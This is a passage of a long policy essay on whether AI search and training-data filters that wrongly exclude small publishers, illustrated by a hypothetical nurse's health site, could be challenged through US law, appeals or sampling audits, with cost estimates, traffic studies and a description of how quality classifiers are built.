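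The distinction between a ranking and the reason for it is the most useful point in these cases for publishers, but it didn't last long in e-ventures' own case. In *e-ventures Worldwide, LLC v. Google, Inc.* (2017), Google first invoked Section 230, a federal law that shields online services when they remove objectionable material in good faith. A different judge, Paul Magnuson, rejected that defence at this stage. Google had decided to remove every site on the same day that an anonymous tipster sent it e-ventures' customer list, and he thought a jury could reasonably doubt its good faith. He then ruled for Google on the First Amendment, comparing the removal to a newspaper editor's choice of stories, which the Constitution protects whether it is fair or unfair, so a jury never considered Google's motives.

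The e-ventures case was a poor test of whether an innocent site would lose, because e-ventures had admitted that one of its sites alone contained 18,000 articles copied from elsewhere. The company had also received much of what due process would have given it. Google wrote to it privately to explain the violations and restored 50 sites within two months. Google could evidently explain its decision in a case that a human analyst had documented.

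All three rulings came from trial courts, whose decisions don't bind other judges. Furman counted only two earlier decisions on the question and called their analysis somewhat sparse. In *Search Engines and Free Speech Coverage*, Tushnet (2016) reports on a discussion of a paper by Heather Whitney and Robert Mark Simpson, who observed that the issue had mainly arisen when people with few resources, some without a lawyer, sued technology giants. No judge in the three cases had to decide whether a legislature could make a search engine explain its decisions.

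### Whether a US law could require reasons

American courts treat an order to publish something differently from an order to disclose facts about a service. For many disclosures they use the test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertising. A state may require a business to give customers "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement serves a legitimate purpose and isn't so burdensome that it discourages the business from speaking. In 2022, two appeals courts disagreed when they applied this test to laws requiring large platforms to explain their decisions to users.

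Florida's law required a platform to send written notice within seven days whenever it acted against a post. The notice had to include a "thorough rationale" and a precise account of how the platform had found the material. A user could claim up to $100,000. The Eleventh Circuit held that this duty was probably unconstitutional, noting that YouTube had removed more than a billion comments in one quarter. If one explanation in a million fell short, and each of those thousand users sued and won the maximum, YouTube would owe $100 million for that quarter. A platform facing that liability might stop removing posts, which is the chilling effect that *Zauderer* forbids. The court let lighter duties stand for now, including publishing the platform's rules and telling users when they changed.

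Texas's law was closer to what a publisher might ask for, because it required platforms to explain removals, let users appeal and generally answer appeals within 14 business days. The Fifth Circuit (2022) refused to strike down these duties as a whole. It reasoned that expense and inconvenience matter under *Zauderer* only if they burden the platform's own speech. The platforms already ran similar appeals for most kinds of content, and the only category they offered as unworkable was YouTube comments. The court left open a later challenge to a particular use of the law, such as its application to comments.

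The courts disagreed about the law, but their rulings also differed partly because the two statutes were written differently. Florida combined vague standards with huge damages. A legislature could require a short reason and an internal appeal without vague standards or huge damages. Some scholars would reject even that. Goldman (2022) argued in *The 5th Circuit Puts the 1st Amendment in a Blender* that the Eleventh Circuit misread *Zauderer* when it let Florida's lighter duties survive.

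In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously set aside both appeals court decisions because neither court had considered the full range of services that the laws covered. Judges now have to decide, for each service, whether the required explanations unduly burden expression. The justices didn't decide whether either explanation duty was valid. Justice Elena Kagan did write for the majority that platforms engage in expression when they curate other people's posts, and that a government can't interfere to get a mix of views it prefers.

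Most commentators focused on that part, but the Court's choice of test for explanations matters more to publishers. Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained* interprets the opinion as settling, with almost no discussion, that *Zauderer* governs platform disclosures. The Washington Legal Foundation, which had urged the Court not to use that test, calls the outcome a disappointment in *Moody v. NetChoice; NetChoice v. Paxton* (2024). Because the winning and losing sides describe the result the same way, their description is probably right. Goldman (2024) expected further appeals and thought a final answer was likely years away.

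So a duty to explain stands a much better chance in American courts than a duty to rank, though a law for websites would face problems that didn't arise with social media. The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* points out that Florida's statute covers some internet search engines, but these explanation duties concern users and their posts. *Zauderer* is about informing customers. The Eleventh Circuit described social media users as consumers who trade their data for access to a forum, but the nurse may not have an account with the AI service that reads her pages. A state could try two new arguments, that she deals with the service by letting it crawl her site or that readers benefit when publishers can catch mistakes.

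The kind of reason a law requires also matters. "Your domain has been on our adult-content list since 2019" is a fact, while "Your health advice is unreliable" is a judgement that the nurse would dispute. The Washington Legal Foundation argued that *Zauderer* can't support compelled speech on controversial topics. A law that required the rule, the date and the page at fault would be legally safer than one that required a justification. It would also be more useful to the nurse, because she can correct a factual error.

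The remedy would be harder to secure. If Van Loo's outside appeals body ordered an AI search service to link to the nurse, it would be telling the service what to publish, and the newspaper and parade cases suggest that courts would reject the order. It would be safer for the body to find only that a label was wrong and let the company decide what to do. Texas's appeal duty also left the decision to the company, because the platform heard its own appeals.

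It is less certain whether these protections extend to choices made by software. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the majority in *Moody* but asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners let a language model decide what counts as hateful. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, Judge Anne Conway said she wasn't prepared at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. If other judges took the same view of AI answers, a company would find it harder to defend its choice of links as part of its own message.

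Training filters may have the weakest claim to be speech. The Eleventh Circuit counts conduct as expressive if a reasonable observer would take some message from it, and it conceded in a footnote that users might not notice subtle changes in how a platform ranks posts unless the platform announced them. No reader can see that a model never trained on the nurse's leaflet. That invisibility keeps her from objecting, and it also makes it hard for the developer to argue that leaving her out was speech. A developer that publishes its dataset, as Hugging Face does, has a better argument, because a published collection is something like an anthology. A company that keeps its data secret would have to compare its filtering to an author's choice of what to read.

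## The case for auditing filters instead of hearing appeals

Even if American courts let a legislature make AI companies disclose something about their filters, somebody has to decide what is worth disclosing. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that lawmakers are wrong to concentrate on reasons and appeals for individual decisions. Her subject is how social media companies decide what to remove and what to show to fewer people. She argues that most people picture this as a court system, in which the company writes rules, a moderator applies them to a post, and an unhappy user appeals to a more senior moderator.

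Lawmakers who share that picture keep adding appeal rights. Douek calls the result "accountability theatre" because staff make the most important decisions when they design the system, before anyone posts anything. In an interview with Hendrix (2022) on the technology policy podcast *The Sunday Show*, she estimated that Facebook had made about 300,000 decisions to remove posts while they were talking, and said that a company will never get all of those right.

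Her description fits training filters better than it fits Facebook, because Facebook pays people to look at some individual posts, while nobody looked at the nurse's pages.

### Who appeals, and what an appeal changes

Douek's best evidence comes from the Oversight Board, a panel that Facebook's owner, Meta, set up in 2020 to hear appeals about posts. In one quarter it received 20 times as many appeals from people who wanted their own post restored as from people who wanted someone else's removed. Douek saw no reason to think that Facebook was 20 times less accurate at removing posts than at leaving them up. People care more about their own posts. A company that adjusted its rules in response to appeals would therefore tend to loosen them, whether or not they were too strict.

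That bias matters less for training filters, which probably exclude too much, so some pressure to loosen them might help. Complaints would still be a poor measure of how often a filter errs because, like the reversal rates in the Eldridge case, they leave out the mistakes that nobody contests.

Douek calls the people who appeal an arbitrary pool. Website owners who appeal would probably tend to be businesses that pay someone to watch their rankings, rather than people like the nurse, who looks at Search Console when she remembers to.

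Winning an appeal may also change very little. Ari Waldman, who reviewed Douek's article for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend each other's work, points out that a moderator can restore a post without changing the training and design that caused the mistake. Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022) lists several mistakes of this kind, including the removal of history videos during a purge of Holocaust denial. Restoring one video doesn't prevent the next historian's from being removed, and restoring the nurse's checklist by hand wouldn't help other pages if the engineer kept the punctuation rule. Deleting a blocklist entry does more, because the entry is itself the rule and removing it readmits every blog on the nurse's platform.

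Nor can publishers appeal a decision they never hear about, and hardly anyone whose pages a training filter drops will hear about it.

Some of Douek's argument is weaker for websites than for posts. She criticises a draft of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, for keeping appeals open for six months after a Facebook post, when people are no longer discussing its subject. The nurse's exercise page will be as useful in six months as it is now, so a late correction would help her more than it would help someone posting about the news. Douek also doubts that extra procedure makes decisions more accurate, and wants data before assuming that human reviewers do better than software, which is a reason to test reviewers but not much of a reason to do without them.

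### What appeals and audits would cost

Some rough sums show what each approach would cost, although only the number of sites is real. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) counts 40.2 million hosts, or 33.1 million registered domains, in that month's crawl. Hosts are the better measure here because a free blog often has its own host name but shares a registered domain with many other blogs. Suppose that a filter excludes 10% of hosts, 1% of the excluded owners appeal, and each appeal takes 15 minutes:

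$$40{,}200{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.01 = 40{,}200 \text{ appeals}$$

$$40{,}200 \times 0.25 \text{ hours} = 10{,}050 \text{ hours}$$

That is about a year's work for five people, which a large AI company could easily afford. If we count registered domains instead, there would be 33,100 appeals, taking 8,275 hours.

But the company gets little for those hours. Suppose 5% of the excluded sites, or 201,000, were excluded wrongly. If 1% of their owners also appeal and the reviewers never make a mistake, the company restores 2,010 sites, or one for every five hours of review, and the other 198,990 remain excluded.

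The result also depends heavily on who appeals. If 5% of the owners of rightly excluded sites appeal, because many are spammers with money at stake, but only 0.5% of the owners of wrongly excluded sites do, the company receives about 192,000 appeals and restores 1,005 sites. At 15 minutes per appeal, reviewers spend nearly 48 hours for each site restored, though they could probably reject the crudest spam faster.

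An audit starts with a random sample of excluded sites. People label each one as rightly or wrongly excluded, and the share of mistakes in the sample estimates the share among all the exclusions. If $p$ is the expected share, $e$ the margin of error, and $z$ a constant that equals 1.96 for 95% confidence, the number of labels needed is

$$n = \frac{z^2 \, p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

To estimate a 5% rate to within one percentage point, auditors need

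$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}825$$

At 15 minutes each, 1,825 labels take about 460 hours. The number of labels needed hardly depends on the number of excluded sites, so 1,825 would be enough for four million sites or four hundred million.

But a single rate for the whole web would hide whether the filter is harder on some publishers than on others, for instance because a quality classifier gives lower scores to certain topics or dialects. Comparing groups of publishers takes 1,825 labels for each group, and an audit of 22 groups would cost as much as the appeals. The cost also depends on how small a difference the auditors want to detect. The last two rows of this table assume they want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap.

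| What the auditors want to learn | Labels per group | Hours per group |
|---|---|---|
| A 5% rate, to within two points | 460 | 110 |
| A 5% rate, to within one point | 1,825 | 460 |
| A 5% rate, to within half a point | 7,300 | 1,800 |
| Whether two groups differ, if their rates are 5% and 10% | 430 | 110 |
| Whether two groups differ, if their rates are 5% and 6% | 8,150 | 2,000 |

An audit can catch a filter that is wrong twice as often about health blogs as about other sites with a small sample, but it needs a large one to prove a gap of one percentage point.

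Random samples are also bad at finding rare mistakes. If one faulty blocklist entry wrongly excludes 40 sites, about one in 100,000 of all excluded sites, a sample of 1,825 has less than a 2% chance of including any of them. But even if only 1% of owners ever appeal, there is about a 33% chance that at least one of the 40 will.

### What an audit would have to publish

Large platforms already publish transparency reports that count the posts they removed. Douek told Hendrix that she had read many of them and was "none the wiser" about whether Facebook enforces its rules effectively. Publishing the number of pages that a training filter dropped would be equally unhelpful. A useful audit would have to report the filter's error rates and describe how the auditors measured them in enough detail for outsiders to check the work.

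The auditors should first publish how they chose the sample. Someone other than the filter's engineers should draw it from a log of which filter removed each page. The blocklist, the punctuation rule and the language check need separate error rates, because a combined rate wouldn't show which of them to fix. The auditors should also sample by site, because a random sample of pages would come mostly from huge sites and would almost never include the nurse's sixty pages. The log has to include pages that the developer kept but barely used. Otherwise a developer could improve its numbers by officially keeping low-scoring pages while training on hardly any of them.

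Outsiders can already do a small part of this without permission. Common Crawl's public data now includes quality and category annotations from IBM's GneissWeb project, and medicine is one of the categories. A few nurses could label several hundred of the low-scoring medical pages. They would be testing IBM's scores, though, and commercial developers may use quite different ones.

The standard that labellers apply can decide an audit's result. If the standard for FineWeb's punctuation filter is the rule itself, the filter's false-exclusion rate is zero by definition. If the standard is the kind of page that the developer meant to keep, excluding the nurse's checklist counts as a mistake. Auditors should therefore publish the labelling instructions and how often two labellers agreed. They should also mix in pages that the filter kept, so that labellers can't guess the expected answer.

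Even careful labellers will inflate the error rate, because rightly excluded sites far outnumber wrongly excluded ones. Suppose 5% of exclusions are mistakes, and labellers misjudge 3% of both the good and the bad exclusions. They will correctly mark 4.85% of all exclusions as mistakes, but also wrongly mark another 2.85%, and so report an error rate of 7.7%. That is well outside the one-point margin. Having experts recheck some of the labels would help, but labelling more sites wouldn't.

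Auditors can group sites by topic, language, size or hosting platform without asking the owners anything. They should choose the groups in advance, because if they estimate rates for 20 groups at 95% confidence, about one estimate will be off by more than its margin of error by chance. They should also publish how many sites the filter excludes in each group. Suppose it excludes 10% of university sites and 40% of small health blogs, and 5% of the exclusions in each group are wrong. The error rate is the same, but the filter has wrongly excluded 0.5% of the university sites and 2% of the blogs.

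A developer could reduce false exclusions to zero by switching the filter off, so a report on them should also include how much junk gets through. In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) argued that companies moderating at this scale will always make errors, and in the interview she said they have to decide which kind they prefer. Her example was Facebook's ban on mask advertisements early in the pandemic, which also caught volunteers who were making masks. Facebook could have enforced the ban less strictly, but more counterfeit masks would have got through. Reasonable people could choose either, but they need to know both error rates to discuss the choice sensibly.

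Finally, the developer should list what it changed and publish the error rate from a fresh sample. If the rate falls from 5% to 3%, two samples of 1,825 pages each are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Retesting the old sample would be much weaker evidence, because the engineers might have fixed only the pages they had seen.

Some of Douek's proposals address problems that no sample would reveal. She wants companies to separate the staff who apply the rules from colleagues with other incentives, such as lobbyists and growth teams, because reporting on Facebook suggested that people elsewhere in the company had interfered with enforcement. The equivalent in an AI search company would be to separate the staff who set trust scores from those who negotiate licences with publishers.

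### Objections to relying on audits

*Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (Klonick, 2023) is the most detailed reply to Douek. Klonick, a law professor whose work Douek had criticised, spends much of it disputing that scholars ever held the view Douek attributes to them. She shows, for example, that Kyle Langvardt, whom Douek cites for that view, had written that individual challenges won't lead to anything systemic. If she's right, Douek's point is less original than it looked but more widely accepted. Klonick agrees that individual decisions are poor signals of what needs to change and that, at scale, a successful appeal often comes too late and offers too little.

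Klonick disagrees that reformers have to choose between audits and appeals. On Facebook, moderators' reviews of flagged posts also led to regular changes in the automated filters, so individual cases helped improve the system. She also doubts that audits would avoid becoming theatre themselves, citing Ethan Bernstein's research on factories, which found that closer observation can lead people to hide more of what they do. Waldman admires Douek's article but similarly worries about compliance that is mostly for show. An AI developer might, for instance, tune its filters to do well on the groups that auditors measure and neglect the rest.

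Klonick thinks it would be dangerous to let a government agency enforce a standard as vague as "quality" on speech. Measuring a filter against its developer's own stated aims avoids most of that danger. This approach also fits Douek's view that American law wouldn't let the government dictate error rates. But a developer could state its aims so vaguely that almost no exclusion would count as a mistake, and an auditor with no power to object could only report that.

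In *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation*, Keller (2022) compares the EU's rules to the map in a Borges story that is as large as the territory it shows. She criticises lawmakers for hoping that enough rules and procedures will make messy human behaviour predictable. Auditors face the same temptation. They can always add another group of publishers, at 1,825 labels per group, but some groups, such as retired nurses who write their own leaflets, won't show up in any data the auditors have.

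For publishers, the biggest problem with an audit is that it doesn't restore any sites by itself. In the example above, a sample of 1,825 would turn up about 91 mistakes, and correcting those would help far fewer sites than the 2,010 restored on appeal. Any further benefit depends on the developer changing the rule, which an audit can't force. A change that fixed slightly more than 1% of the mistakes would restore more sites than the appeals, and one that fixed half would restore about 100,000.

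Some mistakes also don't come from a faulty rule. Suppose the nurse moves her site to a domain name that once belonged to a casino. The blocklist entry was correct when someone wrote it and became wrong when she bought the name. She could explain this in two sentences, whereas auditors would find it only by luck.

An average error rate is also unlikely to satisfy people who already distrust the company. Learning that the filter is right 95% of the time probably wouldn't reassure the nurse. *The Role of Quasi Judicial Oversight* (Chu, 2026) presents the Oversight Board and the Digital Services Act as responses to public distrust of platforms' decisions and the opaque systems behind them.

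### Combining audits with appeals

The Oversight Board offers some evidence that individual cases can change a whole system. Douek herself writes in *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term* that the Board defied its skeptics in many ways, brought about meaningful reforms of Meta's moderation systems and shed light on how the company makes decisions. But its power lasts only as long as Meta allows. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* adds that the Board has avoided the hardest questions and hasn't provided useful ways to measure its impact, so it's hard to say how much good the reforms did. Unlike a typical appeals desk, the Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which may explain why a few cases could have wider effects.

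An AI company could audit its page-level filters by sampling and hear appeals only when it has excluded a whole site, through a blocklist entry or a label attached to the site. The owner then has a specific decision to contest and often knows something relevant to it. If one in ten of the excluded sites in the example, or 402,000, fell into this category, a 1% appeal rate would produce 4,020 appeals, which would take about 1,000 hours to hear. If better notice raised the rate to 10%, the company would be back to 40,200 appeals and 10,050 hours, but the hours would go to disputes that a reviewer can settle by checking facts.

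Audits and complaints would also improve each other. An audit estimates $p_0$, the error rate under the existing procedure in the Mathews inequality, so it would show which filters make enough mistakes to justify appeals. Auditors could use complaints to find the rare mistakes that their samples miss. A company could promise to read every complaint but not to answer each one, and investigate when several pointed to the same rule. Douek might well accept something like this, since her proposals include a complaints mechanism and combined claims.

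Auditors can also use individual explanations. The EU keeps a public database of the statements of reasons that platforms write for users, and AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, sees it as a way for researchers and journalists to question platforms' decisions.

Before appealing, site owners could check whether they caused the problem themselves. Common Crawl publishes a free guide to checking whether AI systems can reach a site, and an owner who finds she has been blocking the crawler doesn't need a hearing.

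Under this arrangement, the nurse could contest the entry for her blogging platform but not the punctuation rule. Her checklist would stay out of the training data until auditors sampled enough pages like it to notice the problem and the developer decided to fix it.

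## What an excluded publisher loses

Whether that wait matters depends on what the nurse would gain by getting in. In the Mathews inequality this is $V$, the loss a wrong decision causes the person it affects. AI search and training need separate estimates of $V$, because an AI search service can send readers to her site today, while a model trained on her pages may never mention her.

### Visits that AI answers take from websites in general

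AI answers reduce visits to outside websites overall, so the nurse would probably lose some readers even if every filter treated her correctly. The best measurement so far is from Agarwal and Sen (2026), *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They had 1,065 Americans who search with Google on a desktop computer install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 randomly chosen participants, the extension removed Google's AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google's normal pages, and the extension sent the rest to AI Mode.

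In the revised results reported by PPC Land, a marketing news site, people made 0.62 clicks to outside websites per search when the extension hid an overview and 0.37 when they saw it, a drop of 39.8% before rounding. The overviews almost certainly caused the drop, because the two groups clicked about equally often on searches where Google would have shown no overview anyway. The extra visits people made when overviews were hidden lasted as long as the others, which is evidence against Google's argument that overviews mostly absorb shallow visits.

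Wikipedia seems to have lost much less. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English articles with their German and French versions, whose readers mostly live where Google hadn't yet introduced overviews by default. Search traffic to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the German and French versions. That average includes readers outside the United States and searches that showed no overview, so the loss per overview was probably larger.

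ChatGPT sends readers to other websites less often than Google does. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. Households visited an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google searches. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a ChatGPT session may cover several questions or need no web page at all. Reference sites received a larger share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, and sites funded by advertising received a smaller one, which slightly favours the nurse.

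No appeal could recover these visits, because nobody made a decision about her site. Their loss still makes an appeal less valuable, since a restored ranking now brings back fewer readers than it once did.

### What a citation is worth

In an article about their experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside AI Overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks. They don't make clear whether they counted clicks from every search or only from searches that showed an overview. For every 1,000 searches that show an overview, the cited sites together get about 30 visits if the study counted only those searches, and about 100 if it counted every search. If an overview cites six sites and they share the visits equally, each gets between 5 and 17, which is small compared with what the top ordinary result gets in the April version of the same study.

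| Position of the page | Visits per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|
| First ordinary result, with the overview hidden | 230 |
| First ordinary result, below an overview | 120 |
| Third ordinary result, below an overview | 20 |
| One of six sites that an overview cites | 5 to 17 |

Even 5 visits may be too high an estimate. PPC Land cites Pew Research Center data on 900 American adults, who clicked a link inside the summary only 1% of the time, though Google disputes Pew's methods. At that rate, each of the six sites would get fewer than two visits.

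If Google wrongly demotes the nurse's page from first place to somewhere nobody looks, she loses about 120 visits per 1,000 searches, and probably her citation as well. If the overview only stops citing her, she loses far fewer visits. For a page that ranks third, the two losses are much closer in size. Some sites appear on the first page only as citations in the overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that, across 55,393 trending searches, 29.8% of the domains cited in overviews weren't on the first page of ordinary results.

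Losing search visitors can close a business. Xu and colleagues mention a travel blog, The Planet D, that shut down after its traffic fell by 90%, and UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% in three years. These cases show how much a publisher can have at stake in search, though neither shows that a filter made a mistake. The nurse earns nothing from her site, so her stake is mostly in women finding her advice.

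A citation might also bring a publisher more clicks on its ordinary search results. The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that brands cited in overviews received 35% more clicks on their ordinary results than brands left out, according to PPC Land. If the citation caused that, it would bring a top-ranked page about 40 extra visits per 1,000 searches, several times what the citation link itself brings. But Google may cite brands that people already know and click on, and Seer's data can't rule that out.

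Reddit offers something closer to a test, because Google's rules let overviews cite its ordinary forums but not its sexually explicit ones, which still appear in ordinary search. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) tracked 105,012 forums from January 2024 to July 2025. After overviews spread to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the ordinary forums rose by 12.0% relative to the barred ones. The sexually explicit forums may have grown more slowly for other reasons, and the study measured comments, not visits. The gain was 2.3 times as large in forums about opinions and experiences as in forums about facts, so a forum where new mothers compare their recoveries might lose more from exclusion than the nurse's exercise page. That is uncertain, because the extra gain for experience-based forums largely disappeared after Google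 introduced AI Mode.

Website owners behave as if a citation is worth something. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) looked at 14,871 sites that already blocked AI crawlers, whose owners were the most likely to use Google's new opt-out setting. A week after the setting opened to all sites, overviews still cited more than 99.5% of these 14,871, and Liu found no sign of a large later departure by mid-November.

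This is weaker evidence than it looks. AI overviews still appear when a single site opts out, so an owner who dislikes them has little reason to opt out, even if a citation brings the site almost nothing. Liu adds that some owners may be waiting for evidence, and that Google reportedly pays about a hundred publishers. Phil Andraos, general manager of Reuters Digital, told Digiday that "there's not enough data" to decide quickly (*Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use*). Search Console's figures on AI features should supply some of that data.

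### What one site gains from being in the training data

Training a model on the nurse's site brings the site no visitors. At most, the model might learn her name or facts she published, and either could affect its later answers.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) found that models answered trivia questions much more accurately when many training documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. They then trained a model without these documents for some questions. Its accuracy fell on questions that many documents had originally covered, but hardly changed on questions that few had covered, because the original model mostly got those wrong too.

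Both results suggest that a single small site loses little by being excluded. If thousands of pages explain pelvic floor exercises, a model learns them without the nurse's page. A model probably won't learn about a free class at a Cardiff clinic that only her page mentions, even if it trains on the page. Larger models did better on rare facts, so today's models may learn more from a single page than the models in that study did.

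But whether a model learns her name depends largely on what other people write. If the clinics that copied her leaflet credit her, a model can learn who she is from their pages even if her own site is on a blocklist.

The nearest available evidence on exclusion from training comes from studies of sites that block AI crawlers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found that large news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly visits within six weeks of blocking. The trade press still quotes the 23% loss reported in an earlier draft. Zhao and Berman suspect that visits fell because chatbots mentioned those publishers less often. Exclusion from training can't easily explain such a quick loss, because blocking a crawler doesn't remove a publisher's articles from models already trained on them. The publishers had also blocked different kinds of crawler,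 and the estimate based only on human visitors was similar but imprecise.

Liu cites work by Yu-Kai Lin finding that news sites fell in traffic rankings when they blocked OpenAI's search crawler, but not when they blocked its training crawler. This fits the idea that, at least for a newspaper in the short run, being included in search is valuable and being included in training is worth little.

Blocking a training crawler doesn't stop citations either. PPC Land reports that 88.2% of the leading news sites that blocked OpenAI's training crawler still appeared in a set of AI citations. But this is weak evidence about exclusion, because a developer may still have older copies of a blocked site or get them from Common Crawl.

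Another approach is to look for a link between a site's prominence in the training data and its later citations. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that websites one standard deviation higher on any of five measures of authority received 21% to 30% more citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. One measure was harmonic centrality, which affects what Common Crawl collects. But the other measures, which included general popularity rankings unrelated to training, predicted citations about as well, so the most likely explanation is that AI services cite well-known sites.

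None of these studies removed one small site from the training data and compared the resulting models, so none measured the effect of the nurse's exclusion. The indirect evidence suggests that the effect is tiny, and a court would want more than that before calling it an injury. In November 2024 a federal court dismissed a suit against OpenAI by the news site Raw Story. PPC Land (2026) reports that the presence of Raw Story's articles in a training dataset wasn't enough without proof of a specific harmful use. A publisher who complained of being left out of a training dataset would face a similar difficulty.

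### Publishers that refuse to take part

Many publishers are trying to get out of the datasets that the nurse wants to enter. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) found that within a year, restrictions had closed off more than 28% of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used training dataset made from Common Crawl.

*Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* (Zhu, 2026) examined 9,611 news and media publishers. Among outlets rated high for factual accuracy, 47% restricted at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% of those rated low. The high-rated outlets were also more selective about which uses they restricted. The share that restricted training was 18 percentage points higher than the share that restricted AI search, compared with a gap of 4 points among low-rated outlets.

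Some publishers don't want to be included in AI search either. Among major news sites, 75% blocked Common Crawl's crawler and 49% blocked the crawler for ChatGPT's search, according to figures from the marketing software company BuzzStream, reported by Search Engine Journal. The Telegraph's head of search optimisation explained that there was "almost no value exchange".

Many well-advised companies refuse to have their work included in training, which weakens the case for protecting inclusion by law. But they refuse partly because they have something to sell. OpenAI has paid for access to Reddit and the Associated Press, and a newspaper that gives its archive away has less to negotiate with. The nurse has no prospect of being paid, and she already gives her leaflet to anyone who asks. A newspaper's refusal shows that free inclusion is a bad deal for the newspaper, but it is weak evidence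 that it would be a bad deal for her.

Publishers that want their articles removed from Common Crawl also have trouble with it. In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, an American trade group, wrote to demand that Common Crawl remove publishers' articles promptly when asked. PPC Land reports that some members had been waiting more than two and a half years. Digital Content Next, another trade group, sent a cease-and-desist letter. Its lawyers said Common Crawl had sometimes told publishers it was complying, then blamed technical costs and delays for incomplete removal. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, denied misleading anyone. He told Search Engine Land (*Publishers push Common Crawl to stop collecting content for AI training*) that it responds promptly to requests and starts a removal process suited to the design of its dataset.

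Publishers who want to leave Common Crawl and publishers who want to know why they aren't in it both need someone at Common Crawl to answer them and record what was done. But their interests conflict over another of the Alliance's demands, that Common Crawl forbid any use of its archive for AI. If Common Crawl agreed and developers obeyed, the nurse would lose her most likely route into training data in order to protect newspapers that could have opted out individually. A permission attached to each site would suit both groups better, provided that Common Crawl could apply it to old copies.

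### Readers and communities

Visit counts miss most of the effect of an AI answer, because most people read the answer and don't click through to a source. Suppose 1,000 people read an overview about leaking urine that leaves out the nurse's page, and she loses perhaps 5 to 17 visits as a result. The readers lose nothing if the hospital's page has the same information, but if only her page explains when to see a doctor, all 1,000 miss that warning. Her traffic figures can't show which of these happened.

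Readers are unlikely to complain about a missing source. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, more than 95% of the people whose overviews were removed either noticed no change or weren't sure, and they were as satisfied with their searches as the other participants. One missing source would probably be even harder to notice.

It is also uncertain whether AI search narrows what people read. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) collected 2.8 million search results and found less variety in AI answers than in ordinary results in every category they examined. They also found that AI answers used fewer credible sources, but Xu and colleagues, using a finer measure of credibility, found the reverse for Google's overviews. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that AI search diversified readers' collective attention in an experiment with 37,561 readers of The Washington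 Post. But every article in the experiment came from the Post, so it can't show what readers lose when a service leaves out an entire publisher.

Zhu's figures give readers another reason to care about false exclusions. If accurate outlets withdraw far more often than inaccurate ones, good pages whose owners are willing to share them become scarcer, and each one that a filter wrongly discards is harder to replace. A developer that is losing reputable newspapers therefore has more reason to check what its filters discard. Zhu studied news, and the same may not be true of health advice.

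A community can lose more than any one publisher, because filters often remove many similar pages together. Kandpal and colleagues found that removing most of the documents about a subject made a model worse at questions it could previously answer. If a language check drops every Welsh page on recovery after childbirth, a model could be left unable to discuss the subject properly in Welsh, though dropping one page would probably change nothing. Welsh speakers would bear most of that loss, and each site owner would have lost too little to bother appealing.

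## How training filters judge quality, and whom they wrongly exclude

Whether Welsh speakers or any other group loses out in this way depends on what a filter treats as a good page. An engineer writes that standard into a simple rule, whereas a quality classifier learns it from example pages.

### How developers build a quality classifier

Developers collect example pages and label them good or bad, or have a language model score them. They train a small, fast program to predict those labels or scores, run it over billions of pages, and discard whatever scores below the cutoff.

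For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, score 460,000 random pages for educational value. They prompted it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, to avoid favouring highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts. They then trained a much smaller model on 410,000 of these scores and tested it on the other 50,000, counting a page as worth keeping if Llama had given it at least a 3. The small model's F1 score, which combines the share of kept pages that were worth keeping with the share of pages worth keeping that it kept, was 82%. This measures how well the small model imitates Llama, not whether Llama's scores were good. If the small model wrongly kept as many pages as it wrongly rejected, it rejected about 18 of every 100 pages that Llama would have kept.

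The cutoff matters at least as much as the scorer. Penedo and colleagues chose a cutoff of 3 because it gave the best balance across benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's abilities. They rounded each score to a whole number before applying the cutoff, so they removed a page scoring 2.4 but kept one scoring 2.6. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a cutoff of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion.

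*DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing ways to build training data, trained its classifier on about 400,000 documents without anyone scoring pages. Half were examples of good text, taken from a collection of chatbot training data and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes this half as mostly conversations with GPT-4. The other half were random web pages, which the classifier learned to treat as bad regardless of their quality.

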